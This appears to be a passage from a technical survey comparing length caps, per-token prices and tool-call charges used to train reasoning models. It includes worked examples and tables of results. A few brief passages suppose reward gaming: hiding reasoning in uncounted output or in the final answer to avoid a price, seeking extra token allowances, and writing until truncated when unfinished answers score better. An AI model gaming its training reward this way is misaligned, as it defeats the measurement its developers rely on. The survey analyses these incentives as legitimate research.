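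For agents, the results on masking conflict. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that masking truncated attempts at software tasks made the reward decline until training collapsed. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), where agents work on scientific code, the run without a mask collapsed. Its mean reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then fell to 0.08, while the masked run's rose from 0.49 to 0.91. The two runs began at different rewards, so the mask may not be the only difference between them. *SWE-Master* attributes its disagreement with DeepSWE, an earlier project that recommended masking, to the starting model and the data. Its model had already learned from many long example attempts. DeepSWE's model had not, and it trained on simpler tasks.

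No scoring rule helps if the cap is far too low. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a first attempt at Countdown with a cap of 256 tokens, which cut off every rollout, so the model had nothing to learn from. With a cap of 1,024, only about 3% of rollouts were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3.

A hard cap can also encourage a model to write too much if unfinished answers score higher than wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an unfinished one 0, a model with less than an even chance of being right does better, on average, by writing until it is cut off. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) tested rewards of this kind under a hard cap and found more truncation, longer rollouts and fewer correct answers than with a plain 0/1 reward. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which uses a ramp similar to *DAPO*'s, guards against this by always giving truncated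 rollouts the full penalty.

### Tightening the cap in stages

A length limit that is ample for one model can cut off most of another's answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, before training, ran past a 4,096-token limit on 90% of hard logic puzzles and 25% of easy ones.

In ThinkPrune, Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the cap in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They trained on 2,470 past competition problems and stated the limit in the prompt. After each stage, they continued from the saved version of the model that gave the shortest answers, among those that had lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on a validation set.

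On two small models, this worked better than starting at 2,000. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview averaged 63.2% accuracy with 3,370 tokens after staged training, and 61.7% with 3,429 tokens after training with the lowest cap alone. On the larger QwQ-32B, staged training made answers shorter (4,494 tokens against 4,824) but no more accurate (82.4% against 82.7%).

The models did not learn to stay under the cap. When Hou and colleagues tested them with a limit of 32,768 tokens, the DeepSeek model that had finished training with a 2,000-token cap averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME 2024. They take this as a sign that the model can still think at length about hard problems. Training may also never have affected those long answers, because a problem on which every rollout hits the cap has no effect on the update.

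### Plain truncation with better optimization

In early work, length caps often reduced accuracy, and researchers responded with more elaborate penalties. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue in *DLER* (NVIDIA, October 2025) that the optimization was to blame. They kept the simplest rule, no reward for responses over 4,000 tokens, and changed three other parts of the training.

In their first change, Liu, Dong and colleagues replaced the standard deviation of each group, which GRPO divides by, with that of the whole batch. At the start of training, nearly half of the problems had no reward in any of their 16 rollouts, mostly because all 16 ran too long. If just one of the 16 finishes with a right answer, GRPO gives it an advantage of almost 4, so a lucky finish has a very large effect. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers shortened under GRPO's division, but with the batch's standard deviation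 it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher at a similar length.

They also loosened GRPO's clipping rule. The original rule affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning.

Finally, they discarded problems on which all the rollouts failed or all succeeded, and sampled others in their place. Without this filter, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. With it, they shortened quickly and then grew again toward the cap, as expected when tokens below the cap carry no penalty and using more of them helps.

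*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method further by removing the normalization within groups and a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The result is ordinary training on the model's own answers, restricted to those that are right and fit under the cap. This excludes unfinished rollouts, so their reasoning doesn't get a negative advantage.

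The table gives average length and accuracy before and after training. The three papers used different sets of mathematics tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The accuracies for DLER are averages of its five test scores.

| Method | Model | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, three stages | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| ThinkPrune, three stages | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
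| ThinkPrune, three stages | QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |
| DLER | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7% → 56.7% |
| DLER | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% |
| DLER, cap of 6,000 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 5,996 → 2,735 | 73.4% → 73.4% |
| On-policy fine-tuning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,178 → 2,186 | 59.0% → 59.9% |
| On-policy fine-tuning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,199 → 2,454 | 73.3% → 72.8% |

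The Nemotron model's average was unchanged, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data, which they think is too easy for a model this strong. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest weight changes, scaled down, to the original model, though this made answers somewhat longer.

The best evidence for their main claim is an experiment in which they kept the new training method but changed the penalty. On the 7B model, L1-Max, Laser (which is based on difficulty) and a cosine-shaped penalty gave different balances between length and accuracy, but none clearly beat truncation. Training with truncation also took less compute, because the other penalties require every rollout to run to its end.

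Chang and colleagues provide an outside check on DLER. They were promoting a rival method, which penalizes only the text after the model first states its answer, and they tested the released models from each method with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Across five tests, the 1.5B DLER model averaged 54.9% accuracy with about 2,500 tokens, while their own averaged 52.0% with about 2,450. DLER was also more accurate at 7B.

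Truncation had the opposite effect for Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL and cut off answers only on problems that the model got right in all eight rollouts. Training became unstable, accuracy collapsed, and answers grew longer on average, with many containing meaningless repetition. They conclude that compression has to be soft.

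This doesn't refute DLER, which kept its cap at 4,000. Li, Duo and colleagues based each cap on the lengths of the model's own right answers, so it could keep tightening as answers got shorter. They also didn't use DLER's normalization. But their result shows that truncation can fail badly even on problems the model has mastered. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) also truncates answers to such problems, but only answers that are extreme outliers in length.

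Caps and penalties are also hard to compare because experiments on penalties usually include a cap. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that this makes it unclear how much of the shortening comes from the penalty. In the warm-up described earlier, a 4,096-token limit shortened responses before any penalty applied.

### One problem under a cap and under a price

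Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability 0.6 if it works for 10,000 tokens, and always fails if it stops earlier. It can also give up at once, which uses almost no tokens and earns no reward. The last column of the table shows the penalty for 1,000 needless tokens on a separate, easy problem that the model solves in 500 tokens.

| Rule | Expected reward for the 10,000-token attempt | Cost of 1,000 needless tokens |
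|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.60 | 0 |
| Price of 0.00005 per token | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Price of 0.00007 per token | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 | 0.07 |
| Cap of 8,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 12,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0 |

The attempt is worth making at the lower price, but at the higher one giving up is better on average, and training will push the model toward giving up. The two options break even at a price of 0.00006, where the total charge for the attempt equals its chance of success. *PACE* (2026) derives a looser bound, requiring the price to stay below 1 divided by the length of the solution, or 0.0001 here. That bound assumes the long attempt is sure to succeed. The limit is lower when the attempt can fail and failed attempts are also charged.

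If only correct answers are charged for tokens, the higher price no longer rules out the attempt, because a success earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and a failure earns 0, for an average of 0.18. The cap of 8,000 tokens rules it out either way, however likely success would be with 2,000 more. The cap also doesn't discourage waste on the easy problem, where the model can write another 7,500 tokens without losing any reward.

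### A price that adjusts to meet a target

Constrained optimization connects the two kinds of charge. Instead of choosing a price, a developer can choose a target length $L_t$ and ask for the highest expected reward among models whose average length doesn't exceed it. The standard method is to turn the limit into a charge:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{L_t} - 1\right)$$

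Here $r$ is the reward for correctness and $\ell$ is the response's length. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price because each token deducts $\lambda / L_t$ from the reward. The training program raises $\lambda$ if answers are too long on average and lowers it if they are short enough.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, a paper of December 2025, apply this to reasoning models. After each update of the model, they set

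$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\lambda + \alpha_\lambda\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}}{L_t} - 1\right),\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the batch and $\alpha_\lambda$ is a step size. With a target of 4,000 tokens, an average of 6,000 and a step size of 0.005, one update raises $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.1025.

The reward they train on departs from the theory in two ways. In the formula for $\mathcal{L}$, an answer shorter than the target earns a bonus, which could teach the model to write almost nothing. Leash therefore charges only for tokens above the target:

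$$\tilde{r} = \text{clip}\left(r - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ell}{L_t} - 1\right),\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

Like a cap, Leash doesn't penalize tokens below the target, but it does penalize tokens above it. Li, Ma and colleagues added the clipping for stability and don't discuss how it affects wrong answers. A wrong answer already gets −1, the lowest value allowed, so extra length can't lower its reward. In practice, the length penalty is therefore gated on correctness.

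Leash did well on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a target of 4,000 tokens. Average length on four competition tests fell from 15,727 tokens to 5,873, and accuracy rose from 33.1% to 33.9%. With a fixed multiplier of 0.1, length was 6,635 tokens and accuracy was 31.5%. On the stronger Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a target of 12,000 tokens cut length by 26% and accuracy by 1.0 point. A target of 8,000 cut length by 38% and accuracy by 5.5 points, almost exactly the same as a fixed multiplier of 0.2. Adjusting the multiplier seems to have been useful mainly where its starting value was a poor guess, and it couldn't meet a demanding target without a substantial loss of accuracy.

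On a single problem with smoothly diminishing returns to length, a cap and a price can lead to the same length if the developer sets the cap at the length that is best under the price. Across many problems the results differ, because a cap sets the same maximum for every problem, while a price lets the model write more on problems where more text helps.

A limit on average length also permits long rollouts that a limit on each rollout would forbid. Nine answers of 2,000 tokens and one of 22,000 average 4,000, which meets Leash's target. A cap of 4,000 on each answer would cut off the long one, which might be the only answer to a hard problem. But a limit on the average doesn't guarantee that every reply will arrive within a fixed time, which some users need.

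Sudden jumps in the chance of success cause another mismatch. In the example above, the chance is zero below 10,000 tokens and 0.6 from there on. The model should use all 10,000 tokens if the price per token is below 0.00006 and none if it is above, so no price makes an attempt of 5,000 tokens the best choice. If every problem were like this and the target were an average of 5,000 tokens, the model would have to attempt half the problems and give up on the rest. A price adjusted to meet that target could easily overshoot, first making every attempt worthwhile and then none.

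### What each makes worth having

Raising the 8,000-token cap by 2,000 tokens would increase the expected reward on the hard problem from 0 to 0.6. A model under such a cap gains nothing by saving tokens on easier work, since it can't carry them over, but it would benefit from anything that gives it more tokens, such as a higher limit or a second session with a fresh allowance.

Under a price of 0.00005 per token, there is no limit to raise, and tokens in a second session would be charged at the same rate as those in the first. The model gains by saving tokens even on easy problems. However, it could avoid the price by doing work that the training program doesn't count. If all 10,000 tokens of its work went uncounted, its expected reward would rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

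Economists call the multiplier $\lambda$ in constrained optimization a shadow price because it measures the value of a looser limit. At the best solution, $\lambda / L_t$ is the reward that allowing one more token on average would add. A rising multiplier therefore means that loosening the limit has become more valuable.

The models in these experiments could not change their caps or prices, so the results don't show whether training under a cap teaches a model to try to get more tokens. Li, Duo and colleagues did guard against uncounted tokens. They measured the whole response, including the final answer, because a model penalized only for its reasoning could avoid the penalty by moving that reasoning into the answer.

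## Penalties that ease on hard problems

A fixed penalty per token is largest on questions that need long answers, so several training methods reduce or remove it on questions that the model finds hard. They measure difficulty by the number of correct rollouts in a GRPO group. In a group of 8, a question that the model gets right 7 times is easy for that model at that point in training, and one that it gets right only once is hard.

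### A price multiplied by the solve rate

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, call the share of right rollouts the solve rate and multiply the price of a token by it. Their method is the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) mentioned earlier. With solve rate $p$, group size $K$ and base price $\beta$, a rollout of $\ell$ tokens earns

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\,\ell\,\max\left(p,\ \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

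Suppose the base penalty is 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and each group has 8 rollouts. The penalty is then 0.07 per 1,000 tokens on a question that the model solves in 7 of 8 rollouts, and 0.01 on a question that it solves in 1 of 8. A 4,000-token answer loses 0.28 on the easy question and 0.04 on the hard one, whether it is right or wrong. Because the multiplier can't fall below $1/K$, a question with no right answers has the same penalty per token as a question with one.

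GRPO can erase this seven-to-one ratio. Xiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0000001, so 2,000 extra tokens lower the reward by at most 0.0002. If 7 of 8 rollouts are right, nearly all the variation in reward comes from the one wrong answer, and those 2,000 tokens lower a rollout's advantage by only about 0.0005. If all 8 are right, dividing by the standard deviation again cancels the size of the penalty, and the advantages of short and long answers differ by about 2. With this $\beta$, ALP would penalize length strongly mainly when every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, rather than gradually increasing the penalty as more rollouts are right. The method is not meant to penalize length strongly when every rollout is wrong.

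This calculation assumes GRPO's usual division and a penalty on length in tokens, and the paper defines its length term in two ways. A test with a smaller penalty suggests that the penalty's exact size matters less than the formula implies. Xiang and colleagues shortened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers on MATH-500 from 2,804 tokens to 679. With $\beta$ ten times smaller, answers still fell to 1,063 tokens. Both runs also had a 4,096-token cap in training, which would have shortened answers by itself.

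### Targets for each level of difficulty

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LASER-D, a method that replaces the length penalty with a target length. A right answer gets a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it fits within the target. A wrong answer gets −0.5 at any length. The training program sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by solve rate, and each level has its own target. With 8 rollouts, 6 or more right answers make a question easy and 3 to 5 make it medium.

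Periodically (for example, every 20 training steps), the program samples new rollouts on a set of about 500 questions and resets the targets. For each difficulty level, it picks the shortest length at which the expected number of right answers that fit is at least one per group. An easy group has at least 6 right answers, so the target only has to be long enough for one response in six. A medium group has at least 3, so one in three must fit. For hard questions the program assumes a single right answer, so the expected number reaches 1 only if every response fits. This rule nearly guarantees that the hard target stays near the 16,384-token limit, as it did throughout training.

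Eight rollouts give a rough estimate of a question's difficulty. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the program will class it as easy about 14% of the time and as hard about 14% of the time. The same answer can therefore receive the bonus at one point in training and not at another, even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

### A choice about whether to think

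Reasoning models usually write their working between an opening and a closing marker and then give the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, train a model to choose whether to do the working at all. If its first token is the closing marker, it has skipped thinking. The advantage of a rollout is

$$A = \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{skip}] + R - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's average accuracy on the same question, measured before training. The bonus $\delta$, set to 0.05 in the main runs, is how much accuracy the developer will give up to have the model skip thinking.

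Suppose the model gets an easy question right 95% of the time with thinking and 93% without. Skipping thinking is worth 0.93 + 0.05 = 0.98, so training favors it. On a hard question with success rates of 50% and 20%, skipping is worth only 0.25, so training favors thinking. The formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't rescale $\delta$.

At the start of training, the model never skips thinking, so there would be no rollouts showing how much reward skipping earns. Zhang and colleagues force half of the rollouts to begin with the closing marker and half with a word such as "Alright". *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) instead teaches the model both modes from paired examples before reinforcement learning begins.

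### Tokens on easy and hard questions

MATH-500 is the easier test in this table and AIME the harder one. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

| Method and model | MATH-500 tokens | Accuracy | AIME tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 2,326 → 646 (−72%) | 81% → 80% | 3,906 → 2,254 (−42%) | 22% → 24% |
| LASER, one fixed target, DeepSeek 1.5B | 5,042 → 1,914 (−62%) | 83.9% → 83.9% | 15,956 → 5,915 (−63%) | 28.9% → 31.0% |
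| LASER-D, DeepSeek 1.5B | 5,042 → 1,872 (−63%) | 83.9% → 84.2% | 15,956 → 5,750 (−64%) | 28.9% → 34.2% |
| LASER-D, DeepSeek 7B | 4,017 → 1,836 (−54%) | 92.6% → 92.2% | 13,414 → 5,379 (−60%) | 53.1% → 58.3% |
| AdaptThink, DeepSeek 1.5B | 4,887 → 1,782 (−64%) | 80.6% → 82.0% | 12,073 → 6,679 (−45%) | 29.4% → 31.0% |
| AdaptThink, DeepSeek 7B | 3,674 → 1,875 (−49%) | 90.2% → 92.0% | 10,306 → 8,599 (−17%) | 53.5% → 55.6% |

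LASER-D saved about the same share of tokens on both tests with the smaller model and a slightly larger share on AIME with the larger one, although I would expect a penalty that eases on hard problems to save a smaller share on AIME. The version with a single fixed target of 4,096 tokens divided its tokens between the tests in almost the same way. The difficulty levels may have helped accuracy on AIME, where LASER-D scored 34.2% against 31.0% for the fixed-target version, but that is a difference of about one problem in 30.

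ALP looks more selective, but its evaluation stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. The starting model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so most of its answers must have reached or nearly reached the limit. Peng and colleagues measured the same model at 8,301 tokens on AIME 2025 with a limit of 16,384. ALP therefore probably shortens answers to hard questions by more than 42%, and some of its accuracy gain may come from finishing before the limit.

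The limit also affects the other evidence for ALP. Xiang and colleagues divided the average tokens on the hardest 30% of questions by the average on the easiest 30%. The ratio was 5.35 for ALP and 2.41 for its starting model. They ranked questions by each model's own solve rate, so an answer that hits the limit is long and also makes its question rank as harder. Such answers raise the ratio whether or not the model has learned anything about difficulty. Arora and Zanette's gated penalty, which has no multiplier for difficulty, reached 4.57, since gating already applies the penalty mostly to questions the model solves.

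AdaptThink has the clearest difference between easy and hard questions, at least on the 7B model, which skipped thinking on 99.6% of grade-school problems from GSM8K and 6.3% of AIME problems. A little of the thinking moved into the answer, where AdaptThink doesn't discourage it. Words such as "Wait" appeared in 4.2% of the 7B model's direct answers, compared with 0.9% when the starting model skipped thinking on the same questions.

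### Spending where tokens buy success

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 theory of rational metareasoning describes how an agent should decide whether to keep thinking. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) presents the value of a computation in this theory as the expected increase in the agent's utility minus a penalty for the time or energy used. The agent carries out the computation with the highest value and acts once no computation has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the aim as maximizing the rewards of decisions minus a penalty for the computation used to reach them. On this view, tokens are valuable only insofar as they help the model succeed, so a model trained with a penalty on tokens should learn to use them where they help enough to outweigh the penalty.

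A reward can state this directly. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the one from the 2024 work on metareasoning, for a question $x$, a right answer $y$ and a chain of reasoning $z$ of length $l(z)$:

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability $\pi$ of the right answer. With natural logarithms and $\gamma = 0.001$, raising the probability from 0.25 to 0.50 gains 0.69, which offsets the penalty on up to 693 tokens, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 offsets the penalty on only 95. Models trained on this reward wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. However, the logarithm rewards relative gains, so going from 0.001 to 0.002 also offsets the penalty on 693 tokens, although it adds only 0.001 to the chance of success.

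A solve rate doesn't measure whether extra tokens help. Suppose a model always solves one question with 6,000 tokens and never with 3,000, and solves another in 1 of 8 attempts at any length. Extra tokens are essential on the first question and useless on the second, yet ALP penalizes each token eight times as heavily on the first. The error on the first question partly corrects itself, because if the model shortens its answers too much, the solve rate falls and so does the penalty. But on the second question, nothing in ALP's penalty reflects whether extra tokens help.

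AdaptThink comes closer to the theory, because it compares success with and without thinking on the same question. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough test. In the next table, "loss" is how many points of accuracy the starting model loses without thinking, and "skips" is how often the trained model chooses to answer without thinking. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

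| Test | 1.5B: loss | 1.5B: skips | 7B: loss | 7B: skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.2 | 87% | 2.8 | 99.6% |
| MATH-500 | 13.4 | 77% | 9.6 | 77% |
| MMLU | 15.1 | 16% | 12.2 | 16% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.4 | 40% | 29.3 | 6% |

The 7B model skips thinking less often on tests where thinking helps more, as the theory predicts. The 1.5B model mostly follows the same order, but thinking helps it about equally on MMLU and AIME, and it skips 16% of the time on one and 40% on the other. For both models, the benefit of thinking differs only slightly between MATH-500 and MMLU, but the rate of skipping differs greatly. Training used only mathematics problems, so the models may be reacting partly to how familiar a question looks. These figures are averages over whole tests, and comparing individual questions might give a different result.

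A model in use has no solve rate to go by, so it has to rely partly on how a question looks. A model trained with AdaptThink chooses whether to think before it works anything out, so it can use only the wording. One trained with ALP or LASER-D can also respond to how the solution is going. Relying on cues is fine when they predict whether more reasoning will help, but they don't always. For example, it is easy to find three whole numbers, negative ones allowed, whose cubes add up to 29, because 27 + 1 + 1 = 29. For 33, nobody found an answer until 2019, and it uses 16-digit numbers. For 32, there is no answer. The three questions differ only in the target number, so a model choosing from the wording would probably treat them alike. Token counts on GSM8K and AIME can't show whether a model is responding to difficulty or appearance, because AIME problems are harder than grade-school ones and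 also look different.

Reasoning models trained without such penalties are poor at matching the length of their reasoning to how much it helps. Chang and colleagues found that the first complete answer DeepSeek's 1.5B model reached on MATH-500 matched its final one in 95.78% of cases, so further reasoning could have corrected at most about 4% of the answers. Across six test sets, about 40% of the model's reasoning came after its answer had settled, whether that answer was right (39.8%) or wrong (42.5%).

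It isn't clear that ALP cuts mainly this kind of waste. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, the trained model's responses were about half as long as before. Repeated phrases and calculations fell by 53%, about as much as length did, while words that signal checking fell by 66%. If the penalty had removed only tokens that didn't help, I'd have expected repetition to fall the most.

### Questions the model never solves

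A solve rate of zero can mean that a question is hard, that it has no solution, or that the answer key is wrong. Writing 33 as a sum of three integer cubes is hard and writing 32 that way is impossible, but both questions would score 0 out of 8. The methods treat groups that score zero quite differently.

DAST, from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, treats every unsolved question as very hard. It gives each question a token budget

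$$B = p\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{right}} + (1 - p)\,\ell_{\max}$$

where $\bar{\ell}_{\text{right}}$ is the average length of right answers and $\ell_{\max}$ was 4,096 tokens. If $p$ is 0, the budget is the full 4,096. A wrong answer scores −1 plus 0.9 times the share of the budget that it uses, up to −0.1. A failed attempt of 1,024 tokens on an unsolved question therefore scores about −0.78, and one of 4,096 tokens scores −0.1. Shen and colleagues use these scores to build pairs of responses in advance and train the model to prefer the higher-scoring one, rather than running reinforcement learning. Between two right answers it learns to prefer the shorter, and between two wrong ones the longer.

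This table compares what the model learns when every rollout in a group is wrong. LASER-DE is a variant of LASER-D that gives a bonus to wrong answers that exceed the target length.

| Method | Reward for a wrong answer | What training favors |
|---|---|---|
| ALP with GRPO | A small charge per token | Shorter failures |
| LASER-D | −0.5 | Nothing |
| LASER-DE | −0.5 within the target, 0 beyond it | Failures longer than the target |
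| DAST | Rises from −1 to −0.1 with length | Longer failures |
| AdaptThink | 0, with a 0.05 bonus for skipping | Answering at once |

AdaptThink's lesson is right for 32, where no amount of thinking will find the numbers, but wrong for a question that the model could learn to solve, because the model stops making the attempts from which it might learn. This may be part of why the 1.5B model skips thinking so often on AIME, where it fails most problems either way. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\delta$ to 0.1, it skipped thinking on 83.5% of AIME attempts and its accuracy fell to 26.7%, compared with 34.8% when $\delta$ was 0 and it almost never skipped.

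DAST's approach worked on problems that have answers. On MATH-500, the 7B model averaged 3,309 tokens and 93.6% accuracy, compared with 4,039 and 93.2% before training. Without the pairs of wrong answers, length fell to 1,625 tokens and accuracy to 90.0%. With only those pairs, length rose to 4,759 tokens and accuracy to 94.6%. Training the model to write longer wrong answers therefore raised accuracy somewhat but used many more tokens. On questions with no answer, like 32, it would not help unless the checker accepted "no solution" as correct.

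DAST's savings also shrink with difficulty. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it shortened answers by 58.5% at the easiest level of MATH-500 and by 40.8% at the hardest. Its results on AIME are less certain. Shen and colleagues report that the 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 70% with slightly more tokens, but the gain amounts to three problems, and each problem was answered once. When Zhang and colleagues retrained DAST on other data and averaged 16 answers per problem, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 45.6%.

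Adaptive allocation shows that a model can learn to use tokens selectively, though the evidence is mixed on whether it responds to the benefit of using more tokens or to superficial features of the question. It doesn't show that the model becomes generally reluctant to use tokens, nor did the designers intend that. On hard questions, ALP reduces the penalty per token and LASER-D sets the target length close to the limit, while DAST ranks long failures above short ones. A model trained in these ways may answer a simple sum in a few words and still use all the tokens it is allowed on a task where success seems to depend on it.

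## Charges for tool calls

A search may find facts that a model can't work out however many tokens it writes, such as the result of last week's election. But a search gives the model far more text to process than the few tokens in its request. The results stay in the model's context, the text it reads before each step, so it processes them again at every later step. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Qwen3.5-9B on GAIA, a set of questions that require research on the web and in attached files. Per question, the model wrote about 1,900 tokens, received 13,100 from its tools, and processed 104,400 tokens of context, counting the same text again at each step. A penalty on the model's own tokens would have applied only to the 1,900.

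A call can also change something outside the conversation. A model can correct a wrong sum in the next line, but if it makes a bank transfer twice, the money goes out twice. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 20 simulated services, including a bank, a shop and a set of smart-home devices, where a transfer lowers the balance for the rest of the rollout. Each rollout had its own copy of the service, so mistakes in one couldn't affect another. The charge is still based on the number of calls, so a transfer is charged the same as a balance check.

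Developers also have to decide what fraction of the reward for a correct answer to deduct for each call. Suppose a first search raises a model's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.85. With a charge of 0.10 per call, the model does best to search once. With a charge of 0.03 it should search twice, and with a charge of 0.25 it shouldn't search at all. Some tasks need no calls and others need many, so developers often charge only for calls beyond a reference number.

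### Choosing the reference

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, take the reference from the training run. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC), records the fewest calls with which any rollout has answered each question correctly. If the record is $n$ calls, with $n$ at least 1, the reward for a rollout with $m$ calls simplifies to

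$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \sin\left(\frac{\pi m}{m + n}\right)$$

A right answer gets a reward of 1 if its number of calls, $m$, equals the record, and the reward falls as $m$ grows. If the record is zero, a right answer with $m$ calls gets $\cos(\pi m/(2m + c))$, where $c$ is the limit on calls. With a limit of four, one call lowers the reward to 0.87 and four calls lower it to 0.50. The published formula also multiplies the whole reward by a constant, but GRPO cancels the constant when it divides by the standard deviation, so a developer can't use it to make the charge stronger or weaker.

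LightSearcher, a search agent from Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, uses the same kind of record with a steeper charge. A correctly formatted answer earns

$$R = 0.5\,F_1 + 0.5\,e^{-0.75\,\max(0,\ m - n)}$$

Here $F_1$ measures the word overlap between the answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The second term applies only when $F_1$ is at least 0.8, so this charge is gated too.

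In both methods, one lucky rollout can set the record for fewest calls. If the model once guesses the right answer without searching, the record drops to zero, and every answer to that question that used search then loses reward. Ye and colleagues object more generally that OTC's reference drifts as the model changes. They describe the reference as the fewest calls in the current group, whereas Wang and colleagues used the fewest found over all passes through the data, which can only fall. Under either definition, a model that learns to make fewer calls lowers the reference for its later rollouts.

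A developer can avoid this by taking the reference from a known solution. Abdelaziz and colleagues count the calls in the reference solution, $n_{\text{gt}}$, and add some slack:

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ m - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{gt}} + \lceil \beta\, n_{\text{gt}} \rceil$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a four-call task has a budget of six, so the fifth and sixth calls carry no charge and a rollout with eight calls loses $\alpha/3$. The slack leaves room for calls that gather information. The charge is needed because another part of the reward gives credit for each required step a rollout covers, so without a charge extra calls could only help. Abdelaziz and colleagues write that harder tasks get proportionally more slack, but the formula gives every task slack of about half its length. Rounding up gives short tasks proportionally more slack, since a one-call task gets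 a budget of two.

CARE-PO also fixes its reference before training. A separate model reduces a successful solution to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the task's budget $B$. A right answer then earns

$$R = 1 + 0.5\tanh\bigl(\gamma(1 - u)\bigr), \qquad u = \frac{m}{B} + (1 - \text{Cov})$$

where $m$ counts repeated calls twice and Cov is the share of the necessary evidence that the rollout's calls turned up. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for evidence, but always less than any right answer. The user chooses between low and high effort with a tag in the prompt, and the tag sets $\gamma$. Near the budget, a call at low effort costs 2.25 times as much as a call at high effort.

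*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) uses no reference for individual questions. It charges from the first call, but only for right answers to questions that more than 20% of the group's rollouts get right. Questions with solve rates of 30% and 100% therefore carry the same charge for the same number of calls. The charge for $m$ calls is $\lambda\sin(\pi m/8)$, with a limit of four calls, so the first call adds the most and the fourth adds little.

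The next table gives the reward for a correct answer when the reference is two calls, assuming the rollout finds all the evidence and repeats no call. The values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are invented. The slack-budget row starts from a reward of 1, and the AdaTIR row leaves out a later adjustment to the advantage.

| Rule | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | 1.00, new record | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
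| LightSearcher | 1.00, new record | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Slack budget, α = 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| AdaTIR, λ = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Once a rollout has succeeded with one call, a two-call answer earns only 0.87 under OTC and 0.74 under LightSearcher. CARE-PO's reference stays at two, but a one-call answer still earns more than a two-call answer, so a fixed reference doesn't remove the pressure to go below it. The charge for missing evidence does more to limit that pressure, because a right answer with no calls has gathered no evidence, so $u$ is 1 and the answer earns the same as one that used the whole budget. Of these rules, only the slack budget has a range in which making one fewer call doesn't increase the reward.

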